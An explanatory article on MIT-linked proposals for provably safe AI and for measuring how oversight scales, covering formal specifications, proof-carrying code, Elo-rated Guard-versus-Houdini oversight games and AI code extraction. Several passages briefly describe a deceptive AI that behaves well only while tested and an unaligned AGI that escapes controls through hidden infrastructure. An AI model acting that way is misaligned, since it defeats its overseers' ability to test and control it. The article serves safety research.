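# MIT Proposals for Provably Safe AI and for Measuring How Oversight Scales

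## Two proposals from one MIT group, and the terms they use

Provably safe AI is an approach in which an advanced AI system may run only if a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the system meets a written safety requirement. In scalable oversight, weaker supervisors, human or AI, oversee AI systems stronger than themselves. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has worked on both. In 2023 he and the researcher Steve Omohundro argued for the proof-based approach. In 2025 he and three MIT colleagues tried to calculate how often oversight would succeed, including when each model in a series oversees the next, stronger one. Both lines of work address how people could keep control of AI that matches human ability across most tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), and later of AI far beyond it (superintelligence).

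### The people and the papers

Tegmark came to AI from cosmology. *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence* (Wiggers, 2018) credits him with data analysis tools for experiments on the microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, 2018) listed his invited talk in Stockholm on 18 July 2018 as "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence". According to one attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), he argued that people cannot easily trust or steer AI they do not understand. Neural networks are especially hard to understand because their behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules that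 someone wrote down.

Five days after the talk, Tegmark began a two-year, charity-funded project. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Intelligible Intelligence*, it aimed to develop an algorithm that turns a neural network into the simplest possible ordinary computer code, which people could read or existing verification tools could analyse. Proof was therefore already one of two intended uses for the code in 2018. In a later statement for the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark went further, saying he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial, since even the smartest system cannot do the impossible.

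Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) developed that idea into a full proposal in *Provably Safe Systems*. Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, had published on the safety of autonomous technology in 2013, and the two trace their approach to that work and to the Stockholm talk. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof of compliance.

A year later the idea had more backers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has 17 authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and two of the best-known figures in the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It describes a family of methods with three parts: a safety specification, a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, and a verifier that connects the two. The paper also relaxes the 2023 demand for a full proof. Where one is out of reach, it accepts a proven upper limit on the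 probability of a violation, and in some cases an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

The oversight study, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), followed in April 2025. Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Tegmark, all at MIT, wrote it. Engels and Kantamneni had studied the inner workings of neural networks. ML Anthology's list of Tegmark's conference papers (*Tegmark, Max*) includes work with Kantamneni on how language models do addition and with Engels on how they represent concepts.

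The proof side's largest experiment came in September 2025. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the Beneficial AI Foundation and MIT that includes Tegmark, tested how often AI can write a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. The team calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program in plain English and accepts what the AI writes. That November, in *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) presented vericoding as the practical route to his older goal of using neural networks to learn, having them write out what they learned as verified code, and deploying only the code.

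Tegmark is the only author common to all four papers. Omohundro did not co-write the oversight study, and Engels, Baek and Kantamneni did not co-write the papers on proof.

### What a program must do, stated exactly

Programmers usually look for errors by testing, which means running the program on sample inputs and checking the results. Testing can find bugs but can rarely show that there are none. A list of ten 32-bit numbers can take about 10^96 different values, so no test suite could cover them all. Bursuc and colleagues cite a security flaw in the Bash shell, a basic component of Unix systems, that went undiscovered for 25 years.

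Formal verification proves that a program meets its formal specification on every possible input, instead of testing a sample of inputs. A formal specification defines, in a language a computer can check, what the program must always or never do. Writing one is harder than it looks, even for sorting a list of numbers.

A first attempt at specifying a sorting program might require that, for every input list, each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof that it meets the specification would be valid even though the program is useless.

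So the specification must also require that the output contain exactly the input's items. If it requires only that every number in the input appear in the output and vice versa, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for a programming language built around proofs, uses this version and calls it intentionally a bit weak for that reason. Counting repetitions fixes the problem. Dafny (2023), the team behind another such language, does this with a multiset, a collection that tracks how many copies of each item it contains but ignores their order.

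The complete specification is short. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) gives it for Rocq, a program that helps people write and check proofs. For a sorting function f, the theorem is:

∀l: permutation(f(l), l) ∧ IsSorted(f(l))

The theorem is that, for every list l, the output f(l) is a rearrangement of l and is in increasing order. The proof has two parts, one for each condition, and neither condition implies the other. A program that returns its input unchanged satisfies only the first, and a program that always returns the empty list satisfies only the second. A proof covers only the properties that the specification's writer thought to include, so even the full theorem does not limit how long the program runs or rule out its sending a copy of the list to a third party.

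The empty-list problem also occurs in practice. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their machine-translated specifications by hand, they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. In some, a language model had dropped conditions while translating from one programming language into another. In others, the human author had left out some of the requirements in the plain-language description.

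Sorting is relatively easy to verify because correctness depends only on the input and the output. Safety usually depends on what happens afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the listener and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Verifying such a requirement takes a world model, a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings that predicts the effects of its actions. If the model is inaccurate, the guarantee may not hold in practice.

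### Why a proof is hard to find and cheap to check

To a computer, a proof is a string of symbols in which each step must follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. Finding a proof means searching among all possible strings of symbols, and their number grows exponentially with length. Two symbols alone can form 2^100 strings of length 100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

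Checking a proof is easier than finding one, because the checker reads the proof once and confirms each step. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a checker for Metamath, a system for writing mathematical proofs, that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compares the task to finding a needle in a haystack, which is hard even though anyone can confirm that they are holding a needle.

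The search is much shorter if the problem can be split into parts. Finding two separate 50-symbol proofs means searching 2^50 + 2^50 strings, about 2.3 × 10^15, which the same computer would finish in 26 days. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to be good at splitting problems, because language models can suggest informal intermediate goals, much as a human programmer reasons about one component at a time.

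People can use an AI they do not trust because checking a proof is easier than finding one. The AI may be mistaken or malicious, and its program and proof may be too long for anyone to read, but a false proof will fail the check. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore conclude that the AI may write both the program and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". People still have to trust the checker, the machine it runs on and the specification. If the AI finds no proof, the program may be faulty, or a proof may exist that the AI missed.

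The amount of software a user has to trust depends on the tools. The 300-line figure is for Metamath. Dafny and Verus, two of the three languages in the vericoding benchmark, use automated logic programs called SMT solvers to establish that code is correct. These solvers are far longer than 300 lines, and the user has to trust them.

### Supervising work that nobody can specify

Much of what people want from AI, such as sound medical research or an honest summary, has no formal specification, so somebody has to judge the result. Developers already use such judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they collect people's preferences among a model's answers and tune the model towards the preferred ones.

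That works as long as the judges can tell good work from bad. A person who cannot follow a long program or a new argument in biology can rate only how convincing it looks, so training on those ratings rewards looking convincing. The stronger the system, the more of its work people cannot follow. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that keep supervision useful when judges cannot evaluate the work on their own. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who may be unable to test a claim alone but can follow an opponent who points out a contradiction in it.

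In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to a system that no human could supervise directly. Researchers had proposed several schemes of this kind since 2018, but Engels and colleagues note that the guarantees for them had been mostly qualitative.

Oversight, like proof checking, relies on work being easier to judge than to produce. This follows from how proofs work, but nobody has shown that it holds for debates or for finding sabotage hidden in code, and it may vary by task. To measure it, Engels and colleagues had AI models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or contain the other, the Houdini, and turned the results into ratings.

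The ratings are Elo scores, a system from competitive chess. If a player's opponent is rated higher by some gap, the player's expected chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

When two players have equal ratings, 10^0 is 1 and each has a one-half chance of winning. For a player rated 400 points lower, 10^(400/400) is 10 and the chance is 1/11, or about 9.1%. At 800 points lower, it is 1/101, just under 1%. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions. Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 1,000 to every score would change nothing.

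The 9.1% applies when both ratings come from the same contest. Engels and colleagues also use a rating of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A 400-point gap on that scale corresponds to different odds in each of their games.

### The standard borrowed from aircraft and reactors

Both proposals start from the complaint that AI developers' safety claims are far looser than those engineers in other dangerous fields must support. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their scheme to drug approval, where a company must satisfy regulators before selling a drug. Dalrymple and colleagues cite aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. They want AI systems that could do as much damage to meet standards at least as strict, and they want developers to have to prove that their systems do.

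For the comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an aircraft fatality rate below 10^-5 per hour, or one in 100,000 hours, and a nuclear reactor core damage frequency below 10^-4 per year, or one in 10,000 years of operation. A fleet of 100 reactors at that limit would have about one such accident a century. They describe both figures as US requirements, but their references don't fully support this. The aircraft figure comes from a Federal Aviation Administration progress report on an agency goal, and the reactor figure comes from a 2001 staff paper that proposed changes to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety policy. The figures are still useful as an indication of scale.

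That scale is hard to reach with ordinary testing. If a system runs for N hours without failing, a standard statistical rule lets a tester conclude, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below about 3/N per hour. Showing a rate under 10^-5 per hour would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous operation. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result holds only while conditions stay as they were in the test, and that a deceptive AI might recognise a test and behave well during it.

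For the proof approach, the number to compare with these limits is the chance that the specification, the world model or the trusted machinery is wrong. For oversight, it is the chance that the Guard loses. Under the Elo formula, a Guard that loses only one game in 100,000 needs a rating about 2,000 points above the Houdini's. But the aircraft limit is per hour, not per game. A Guard that played one game every minute could lose only about one in six million, which requires a lead of roughly 2,700 points.

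## The theoretical case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro call their 2023 paper a manifesto, and it contains no experiments. They sketch a chain of software and hardware and argue that nothing else can guarantee control of AGI. The sketch doesn't depend on that argument, since a government could want its DNA laboratories and data centres built this way while doubting that it is the only way to guarantee control.

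### From a learned skill to code with a proof

The design has three steps. AI first discovers an algorithm or a body of knowledge, as neural networks already do when they learn to translate between languages. AI then rewrites the discovery as proof-carrying code, software that can produce on demand a formal proof that it will meet certain specifications when run. The last step is a global industry standard under which powerful hardware and operating systems run only proof-carrying code, with specifications that get stricter as the risk increases.

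George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in his 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program attaches a proof, which the receiving computer checks before running the program. The first uses proved narrow properties, such as that a program never treats one type of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro expect machine learning to extend the method to much richer properties, because it can find proofs too complex for people to construct. They also expect checking to take almost no computing time, because an operating system can record which programs have passed and check each one only once.

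Producing such code takes four tasks: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the program, and proving that the program meets the specification. People have traditionally done all four. Machine learning now finds algorithms better than people can for many purposes. Under the proposal, people would keep control of the specification, with AI helping to spot omissions. The proposal identifies writing the program and the proof as the hard parts, and the vericoding experiments measure how well AI now does both.

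### Why the finished system would be ordinary software

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. They hold it partly because the inner workings of a language model look far too messy to verify. They also argue that people would lose little by giving up the network.

A network's output changes smoothly when its numerical parameters change, so a training algorithm can repeatedly calculate and make the small adjustments that reduce the error. Ordinary programs can't be improved this way. Changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. This explains why networks beat other methods at learning. The paper argues that this advantage disappears once training ends, because a trained network is one way to arrange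 a large parallel calculation, and conventional software could do an equivalent calculation on the same chips.

Their evidence for this is thin. They cite a paper that Tegmark co-wrote, in which conventional methods outperformed neural networks at estimating values between known data points in a few dimensions. That task is far simpler than conversation or translation, and they acknowledge that learned systems outperform anything people know how to code at those tasks.

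They suggest two ways to get the knowledge out of a network. A language model could write down what it knows as code, much as a physicist can write equations for a ball's motion, which the brain predicts without them. Or a second AI with full access to the network's parameters could work out the algorithm inside it. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. They also raise a problem with the first approach. Humans are the only species that can turn much of their own unspoken knowledge into code, so an AI may need to reach human level before it can do the same, and some researchers think that will be too late.

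In a 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that the extractable share of a network's knowledge grows with the network's intelligence. If so, the most capable systems might be the easiest to replace with code. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that explicit software will commercially outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Some tasks would then still need networks, and people would still have to deal with the risks.

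In the Bayesian Investor blog's 2023 review of Tegmark and Omohundro, the reviewer raised another difficulty, with training. The proposed hardware runs only proven code, but developers must run a new network to train it, before anyone has proved anything about it. A possible solution is to prove instead that the training software lets nothing the network computes leave the training run except through the verification process. The reviewer thought this possible but well beyond his own expertise, and noted that developers could no longer freely test an unsafe network to learn why its proof had failed.

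### Devices that check before they act

A proof protects people only if something stops unproven programs from running. The proposed safeguard is provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices that provably meet a specification. The proposal's examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that cannot fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most advanced AI) that runs only proof-carrying code.

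A provable contract is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it allows an action. It generalises the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that completes a transaction automatically once its conditions hold, to physical systems such as drones and chemical plants. The hardware could accept several kinds of evidence, such as a cryptographic signature showing who authorised the action, the proof attached to a program, or a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the data behind it. People usually keep ordinary contracts because a court can punish them if they don't, whereas a provable contract would make a breach physically impossible. In a 2023 talk, Tegmark said that "provable" meant the laws of physics rule out the harm, not that a judge could be persuaded.

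Anyone who can rewrite a contract can defeat it, so the proposal includes provable meta-contracts, which limit how people may create or change other contracts. A meta-contract might specify a voting procedure for updates or require every contract to obey local law. At the highest level, meta-contracts might encode basic human values that all contracts must respect.

Attackers can also open the device itself. Some chips use sensors to detect tampering and then erase their secret keys, a defence called zeroisation. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack, which is far more than today's products offer, and they list this as an unsolved problem. They also note that an attacker who deliberately triggers the erasure can disable the device. The Bayesian Investor reviewer found the paper inconsistent here, because it claims mathematical certainty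 but aims only to make sensors more reliable.

If such chips existed, even very simple rules that don't require a definition of harm would be useful. AI software could carry an expiry date, or run only within certain geographic limits. A regulator could issue short-lived cryptographic tokens that GPUs need in order to keep working, and could shut down an AI system by withholding them.

### An order at a DNA synthesis machine

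Tegmark and Omohundro take a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. A terrorist group uses AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA, disperses the virus with drones and publicises the attack with social media bots. The authors want provable systems to block the plan at each stage. Under their definitions, the DNA order would meet these obstacles:

1. The group asks a design program for the sequence. The GPU has checked the program's proof, and the program's specification forbids it to output any design without a proof of safety.
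2. The group gets a sequence elsewhere and sends it to a laboratory. The synthesis machine's contract requires a proof that the sequence satisfies the machine's safety rule.
3. The checker inside the machine reads the proof. If the proof is missing or any step fails, the machine does not start.
4. An insider opens the case to get around the checker. Sensors detect the intrusion, and the device erases the keys that it needs to operate.
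5. The insider tries to loosen the rule instead. The meta-contract allows changes only through a set procedure, such as a vote.

The remaining obstacles depend on the rule built into the machine. If the rule is that the DNA must be safe for humans, somebody has to define safety in terms of molecules. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has replied that he and Tegmark never meant the machine to work out which sequences are safe. A biosafety board, for example, would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those.

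With such a list, the rule is trivial to check, and the difficult part is proving that the machine never makes anything else. But the list would hinder researchers, who often need sequences that nobody has made before and that would not be on it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an intermediate option, a system that verifies that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit, while still accepting sequences that could benefit health. This serves researchers better, but it again needs a model connecting molecular structure to disease.

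### The argument that there is no other way

The argument that provable safety is "the only path to controllable AGI", as the paper's title claims, starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem concerns axioms, which are the statements a proof takes for granted, and their models, which are the mathematical structures in which all the axioms hold. If a statement is true in every model of the axioms, it can be proved from them. So if a statement can't be proved from the axioms, it is false in at least one model.

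Tegmark and Omohundro combine this with the fact that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

For example, a door controller might have two bits of memory, one recording whether the door is unlocked and the other whether someone has entered the right code. It then has four possible states. Listing every state the controller can reach and checking that "unlocked, no code" is not among them proves that the door never unlocks without the code. If that state is on the list, the steps leading to it are an attack. For any finite, fully described machine, there is either a proof like this or an attack.

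A sufficiently powerful AGI may find the attack, and will use it if the AGI or the person controlling it is malicious. Infrastructure could in theory be safe without a written proof, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, both of which a clever adversary can manipulate, so the authors trust only explicit proof. They think it is worth very large sums, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion in a world economy of about $105 trillion a year.

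Omohundro has since said that readers often reverse the logic. He and Tegmark claim that if a system guarantees a property, a proof of that property exists, and that finding the proof is very valuable. They do not claim that formal methods can guarantee any property someone wants.

### Where the argument fails

The first weakness is that failing to find a proof does not show that none exists. A proof can list every state of a four-state system, but a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and about 10^2466 possible states, far too many to write down. Shorter proofs often exist because a good argument covers many states at once, but the completeness theorem puts no useful limit on their length. The Bayesian Investor reviewer accepted the step only on the assumption of unlimited computing power and safety properties that match exactly what people need. If the property is stricter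 than necessary, a system may violate it and still be harmless.

Likewise, an attack can exist without anyone being able to find it, and encryption depends on this. Someone who guesses a 128-bit key can read the message, so a way to violate its secrecy always exists, but an attacker would have to search about 3.4 × 10^38 keys. Proofs in cryptography usually show that breaking a system is as hard as solving some mathematical problem, and nobody has proved that the problem itself is hard. The contracts in Tegmark and Omohundro's design rely on cryptographic signatures, so their scheme would also depend on violations that exist but are too hard to find.

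The argument also applies a theorem about mathematical structures to physical systems. The theorem covers a physical system, such as a laboratory, only if the axioms describe it correctly. If the axioms omit relevant facts, a property that the real system cannot violate may have no proof. If they include a false statement, a proof may exist for a property that the real system does not have. Tegmark and Omohundro note that a physical system can be approximated as a computation, and they list bounding the approximation error as an open challenge.

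A proof from false axioms gives no protection, even if a computer has checked it. Omohundro gave an example in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. Engineers calculate a structure's strength from the known properties of steel beams, so an adversary who interferes with the beams' manufacture can make the calculation wrong without changing it. He proposes modeling the ways assumptions can fail and stating every security claim relative to a defined class of attackers. This is sound practice, but a superintelligent attacker may do something that whoever defined the class did not think of.

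*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point from a position at least as alarmed about superintelligence. It does not call for a proof and says one is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works.

Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that even the most powerful AGI cannot prove a falsehood is correct only when the axioms are true and the checker works. The rest of their reasoning supports a weaker conclusion than the one in their paper's title. If a system is secure against every attack possible within a correct description, a proof of its security exists. Relying on a system for which nobody has found such a proof is risky against a strong adversary, but the system will not necessarily fail.

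### Objections from incompleteness and undecidability

Critics have used Gödel's incompleteness theorem against the idea of controlling AI. If a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a computer, and is rich enough for arithmetic, then some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from it. Sawsan Haider, a researcher at Cambridge, includes this theorem among five reasons for thinking that complete control of AGI, with fully predictable actions and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable.

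The two theorems do not conflict. A true statement about numbers that has no proof is false in some other structure that satisfies the axioms, so it is not true in every model. Tegmark and Omohundro need their remark about finite computers for this reason. A complete description of a finite machine rules out such alternative structures, and an exhaustive search would settle any question about which states the machine can reach. Incompleteness is therefore a weaker objection to their scheme than the length of the proofs.

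Rice's theorem, which is closer to practice, rules out any general procedure that decides, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs or none have it. Suppose a procedure could tell, for every program, whether it will ever launch a missile. For any program P, one could write a second program that runs P in a sealed simulation and launches a missile once P has finished. Applying the procedure to the second program would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to decide this for every P.

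In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued on such grounds that nobody could ensure a superintelligence stays contained. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives a simple counterexample. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but it does not rule out proofs about particular ones. Engineers have proved a whole operating system correct. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disagreed with Alfonseca and colleagues, concluding that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether people can decide such traits of a machine.

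Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he and Tegmark do not need to verify general software because they are designing systems to be verifiable. A proof checker checks the proof supplied with each program and rejects the program if the proof is missing or faulty, so it never has to determine whether an arbitrary program is safe.

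This answers the objection, but the checker will also reject some safe programs because their developers could not find a proof. If the most useful programs are among those, developers will want to run them anyway. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) identifies a related tension. Under its strict formal definitions, an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and at least as capable as people all at once. According to the paper, looser definitions avoid this result and may still suffice for many practical uses.

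### The 2024 version: guarantees relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues restated the idea in 2024 as "guaranteed safe AI". They put the assumptions about the world, which the completeness argument had left in the background, into a component of their own. Their formal definition has four parts:

- a policy π, which takes everything the AI has observed and done so far and gives probabilities for its next action;
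- a world model m, which takes a state of the world and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI then observes;
- a safety specification ψ, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model;
- a verifier V, which computes or estimates ψ(π, m).

The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls within a permissible range. For example, ψ could be the probability that a chemical plant's control system releases a toxic gas within a year, and the permissible range could be anything below one in a million.

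The world model gives a set of distributions because the modellers may have no good grounds for choosing a single one. Human behaviour is the clearest case. Nobody can write an accurate and readable model of a person, so the proposed model allows many possible behaviours for each person. The verifier must show that the system is safe under all of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each component by how much safety it would give if it worked:

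| Component | Lowest grade | An intermediate grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds (5) |
| Specification (0 to 7) | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3) | Everything people might want, in every context (7) |
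| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Automated attempts to provoke failures, using the system's internal states (5) | A proof short enough for people to read (10) |

They want a verifier at grade 8 or above for strong guarantees. At grade 8, a calculation shows how much of the system's range of states the tests have covered after a limited time. At grade 9, the verifier puts a firm upper limit on the probability of failure, and a full proof is the case where that limit is zero.

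This is weaker than the 2023 standard of impossibility, and a simple formula in the paper shows what a probabilistic guarantee is worth. Suppose a policy provably satisfies its specification in the world model over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy will satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in a million, the guarantee is about 99% over 10,000 steps but only about 37% over a million steps. The paper therefore suggests approving systems for limited periods and verifying them again before renewal. It also calls for monitors that detect signs that the world model is wrong, and for a trustworthy backup that can take over, since a self-driving car, for instance, cannot just switch itself off on a motorway.

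People have to estimate ε from evidence, because no proof gives its value. An intelligent adversary may steer events towards situations where the model is wrong, raising the error rate when it matters. Omohundro has made a related point about adversaries who influence apparently random variables.

The 2024 paper is also less absolute about the alternatives. It argues that its approach may still be necessary, because testing alone cannot rule out rare failures or a deceptive system, but says the approach "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. Another possibility is to extract a readable policy from a network and prove things about it directly, with no separate world model. The paper suggests that this would often be harder, just as a program that plays chess well is much more complicated than the rules of chess. It recommends a portfolio of methods, including ordinary testing.

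The 2024 version is broader in other respects, since it allows the deployed AI to remain an unreadable network rather than conventional software, provided the verifier and world model together establish that the system or its outputs satisfy the specification. Omohundro took the same position in a reply to a comment on the post he wrote with Goldhaber. He wrote that an AI would have to produce a program or control policy together with a proof, and that if it cannot, "it has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". One participant in the discussion accepted that verification could improve a great deal but thought this requirement would almost certainly be cripplingly uncompetitive if it applied to every potentially dangerous use.

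The framework also extends beyond computers, with examples ranging from code translation to household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate. This breadth makes the framework harder to achieve, because its world model must include every potential future effect relevant to the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. Second, an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world, so adequate models are possible. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

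The last reply is the best of the three, since outsiders can challenge a written assumption. The argument from dangerous AI is less convincing. An AI might predict the world well using billions of parameters that people could not read or audit. An attacker also has to predict only the path it chooses, while the verifier has to cover all of them. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework has moved the problem instead of solving it, because somebody must still show that the world model matches reality. He would rather list the dangers directly and ask why each would or would not occur. He declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper, although he supports research on formal verification as one method among several.

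### Who decides what counts as safe

In the 2023 design, people write the specification, with AI helping to make it complete. Dalrymple and colleagues add that collective deliberation should ideally decide how much risk the specification allows. They see this as a benefit for democracy, since regulators and the public can read a written specification and dispute it.

Neither group claims to know how to write "do not harm humans" formally. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that work on provable safety is not premature even so, because proofs can bring large gains where requirements are easy to specify, particularly in cybersecurity. For example, it is easy to write a formal requirement that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials.

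Critics replied that the dangerous cases are hard to define formally. In a LessWrong discussion of a review of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, one commenter considered the review's example of requiring AI to refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses. The commenter argued that nobody knows how to define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" as mathematical properties of an AI's inputs and outputs, or can even write down a function that determines whether a picture contains a dog. The best available definition is whatever a trained network computes, so a proof using that definition would show only agreement with the network.

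Another commenter asked who would check the specification if AI wrote it. An AI might turn "no one can fly this plane into a building" into pages of mathematics that are as hard for people to read as the parameters of a network. Omohundro answered that nobody needs to trust the AI, since anyone can check its proofs. The commenter pointed out that checking a proof doesn't check the specification, which is the part he expected people to need an AI's help with.

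Omohundro's fuller answer was to begin with coarse rules. Many apply to almost any program, such as rules against running forever, writing outside its own memory or exposing private information. For physical dangers, he would start from existing rules, such as those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biohazard laboratories, and turn them into a form a device can check. He thinks coarse constraints are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that deciding which actions need them should be one of humanity's main tasks for the next decade.

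Dalrymple and colleagues went further and proposed a definition of harm. An event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose the default for a patient is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a drug leaves the patient at 0.4. The drug did harm if withholding it would have left the patient at 0.7, but not if every alternative would have left the patient at 0.3. The definition is precise, but applying it requires someone to supply the default, the values and the model of what would otherwise have happened, and people disagree about these. Dalrymple and colleagues describe applying the definition in a complex world model as, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

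They also considered learning the specification from human choices, but found serious problems. Most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit many different sets of preferences, and the learned specification is usually unreadable. A simpler measure that tracks harm in normal conditions may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for that measure. They note that other approaches to AI safety also need some formal account of what the system should aim for. They expect AI to help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree.

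Coarse rules leave a gap that better drafting may not close. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one reader distinguished between proving that a program does what its owner wants and proving that it harms nothing else. The first extends current methods. The second would require the proof to cover every way other systems can break, including an undiscovered flaw in a database on a distant server that innocent-looking requests might trigger.

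In the same discussion, Omohundro said he focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. Another participant objected that an unaligned AGI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, where none of the protected devices would constrain it. Omohundro agreed that the problem was potentially huge. He has designs for a world in which all AIs run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before then the most dangerous.

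## Experiments in which AI writes and proves code

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to run only proof-carrying code depends on AI doing work that people do slowly or not at all. In 2024 Tegmark's group tried to extract algorithms automatically from small neural networks. In 2025 it tested how often language models can write a program and its proof from a human specification. The group has since moved on to real software, including the code of the messaging app Signal.

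### Turning a small network into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a method called MIPS that turns a trained network into a Python program without human help. They used recurrent neural networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory called the hidden state. At each step the network computes

h_new = f(h_old, x) and y = g(h_new)

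where x is the current item, h is the hidden state and y is the output. After training, f and g are masses of numbers that nobody can read. MIPS tries to replace each with a short formula:

1. It trains networks of different sizes on examples of a task and looks for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. It simplifies that network. Many sets of parameters produce identical behaviour, so MIPS converts the parameters to a standard form and rounds any that lie within 0.01 of a whole number.
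3. It records the hidden states and works out which bits or whole numbers they represent.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the network's behaviour on those bits or numbers, and puts them into a Python loop.

For binary addition, the 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which can represent two bits. These turned out to be the output digit and the carry. The resulting program adds one column at a time, the way children learn to. If both digits are 1 and the carry is 1, the total is 3, or 11 in binary, so the program writes 1 and carries 1.

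Other programs were correct but odd. The program that adds the last two numbers in a list stores 99 minus the previous number, then subtracts the result from 99 to get the number back.

The researchers tested MIPS on 62 tasks and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, which saw examples of each task and had three tries at writing a program. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Only MIPS solved 13 of the tasks, only GPT-4 Turbo solved 11, and neither solved 19. The researchers warned that these results could not show that MIPS was the better programmer, because language models can write complicated programs of kinds the benchmark leaves out.

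The result is more useful as a measure of how well MIPS extracts algorithms. The researchers had dropped every task on which no network reached 100% accuracy, so in all 30 failures a network had learned the task and MIPS could not extract the algorithm. It extracted binary addition but failed on addition in bases 3 to 7. Some networks stored information in continuously varying quantities, but MIPS is designed for distinct states. In others, noise put a few wrong values in the tables from which MIPS derives its formulas. Every network that MIPS converted had a hidden state of at most seven numbers.

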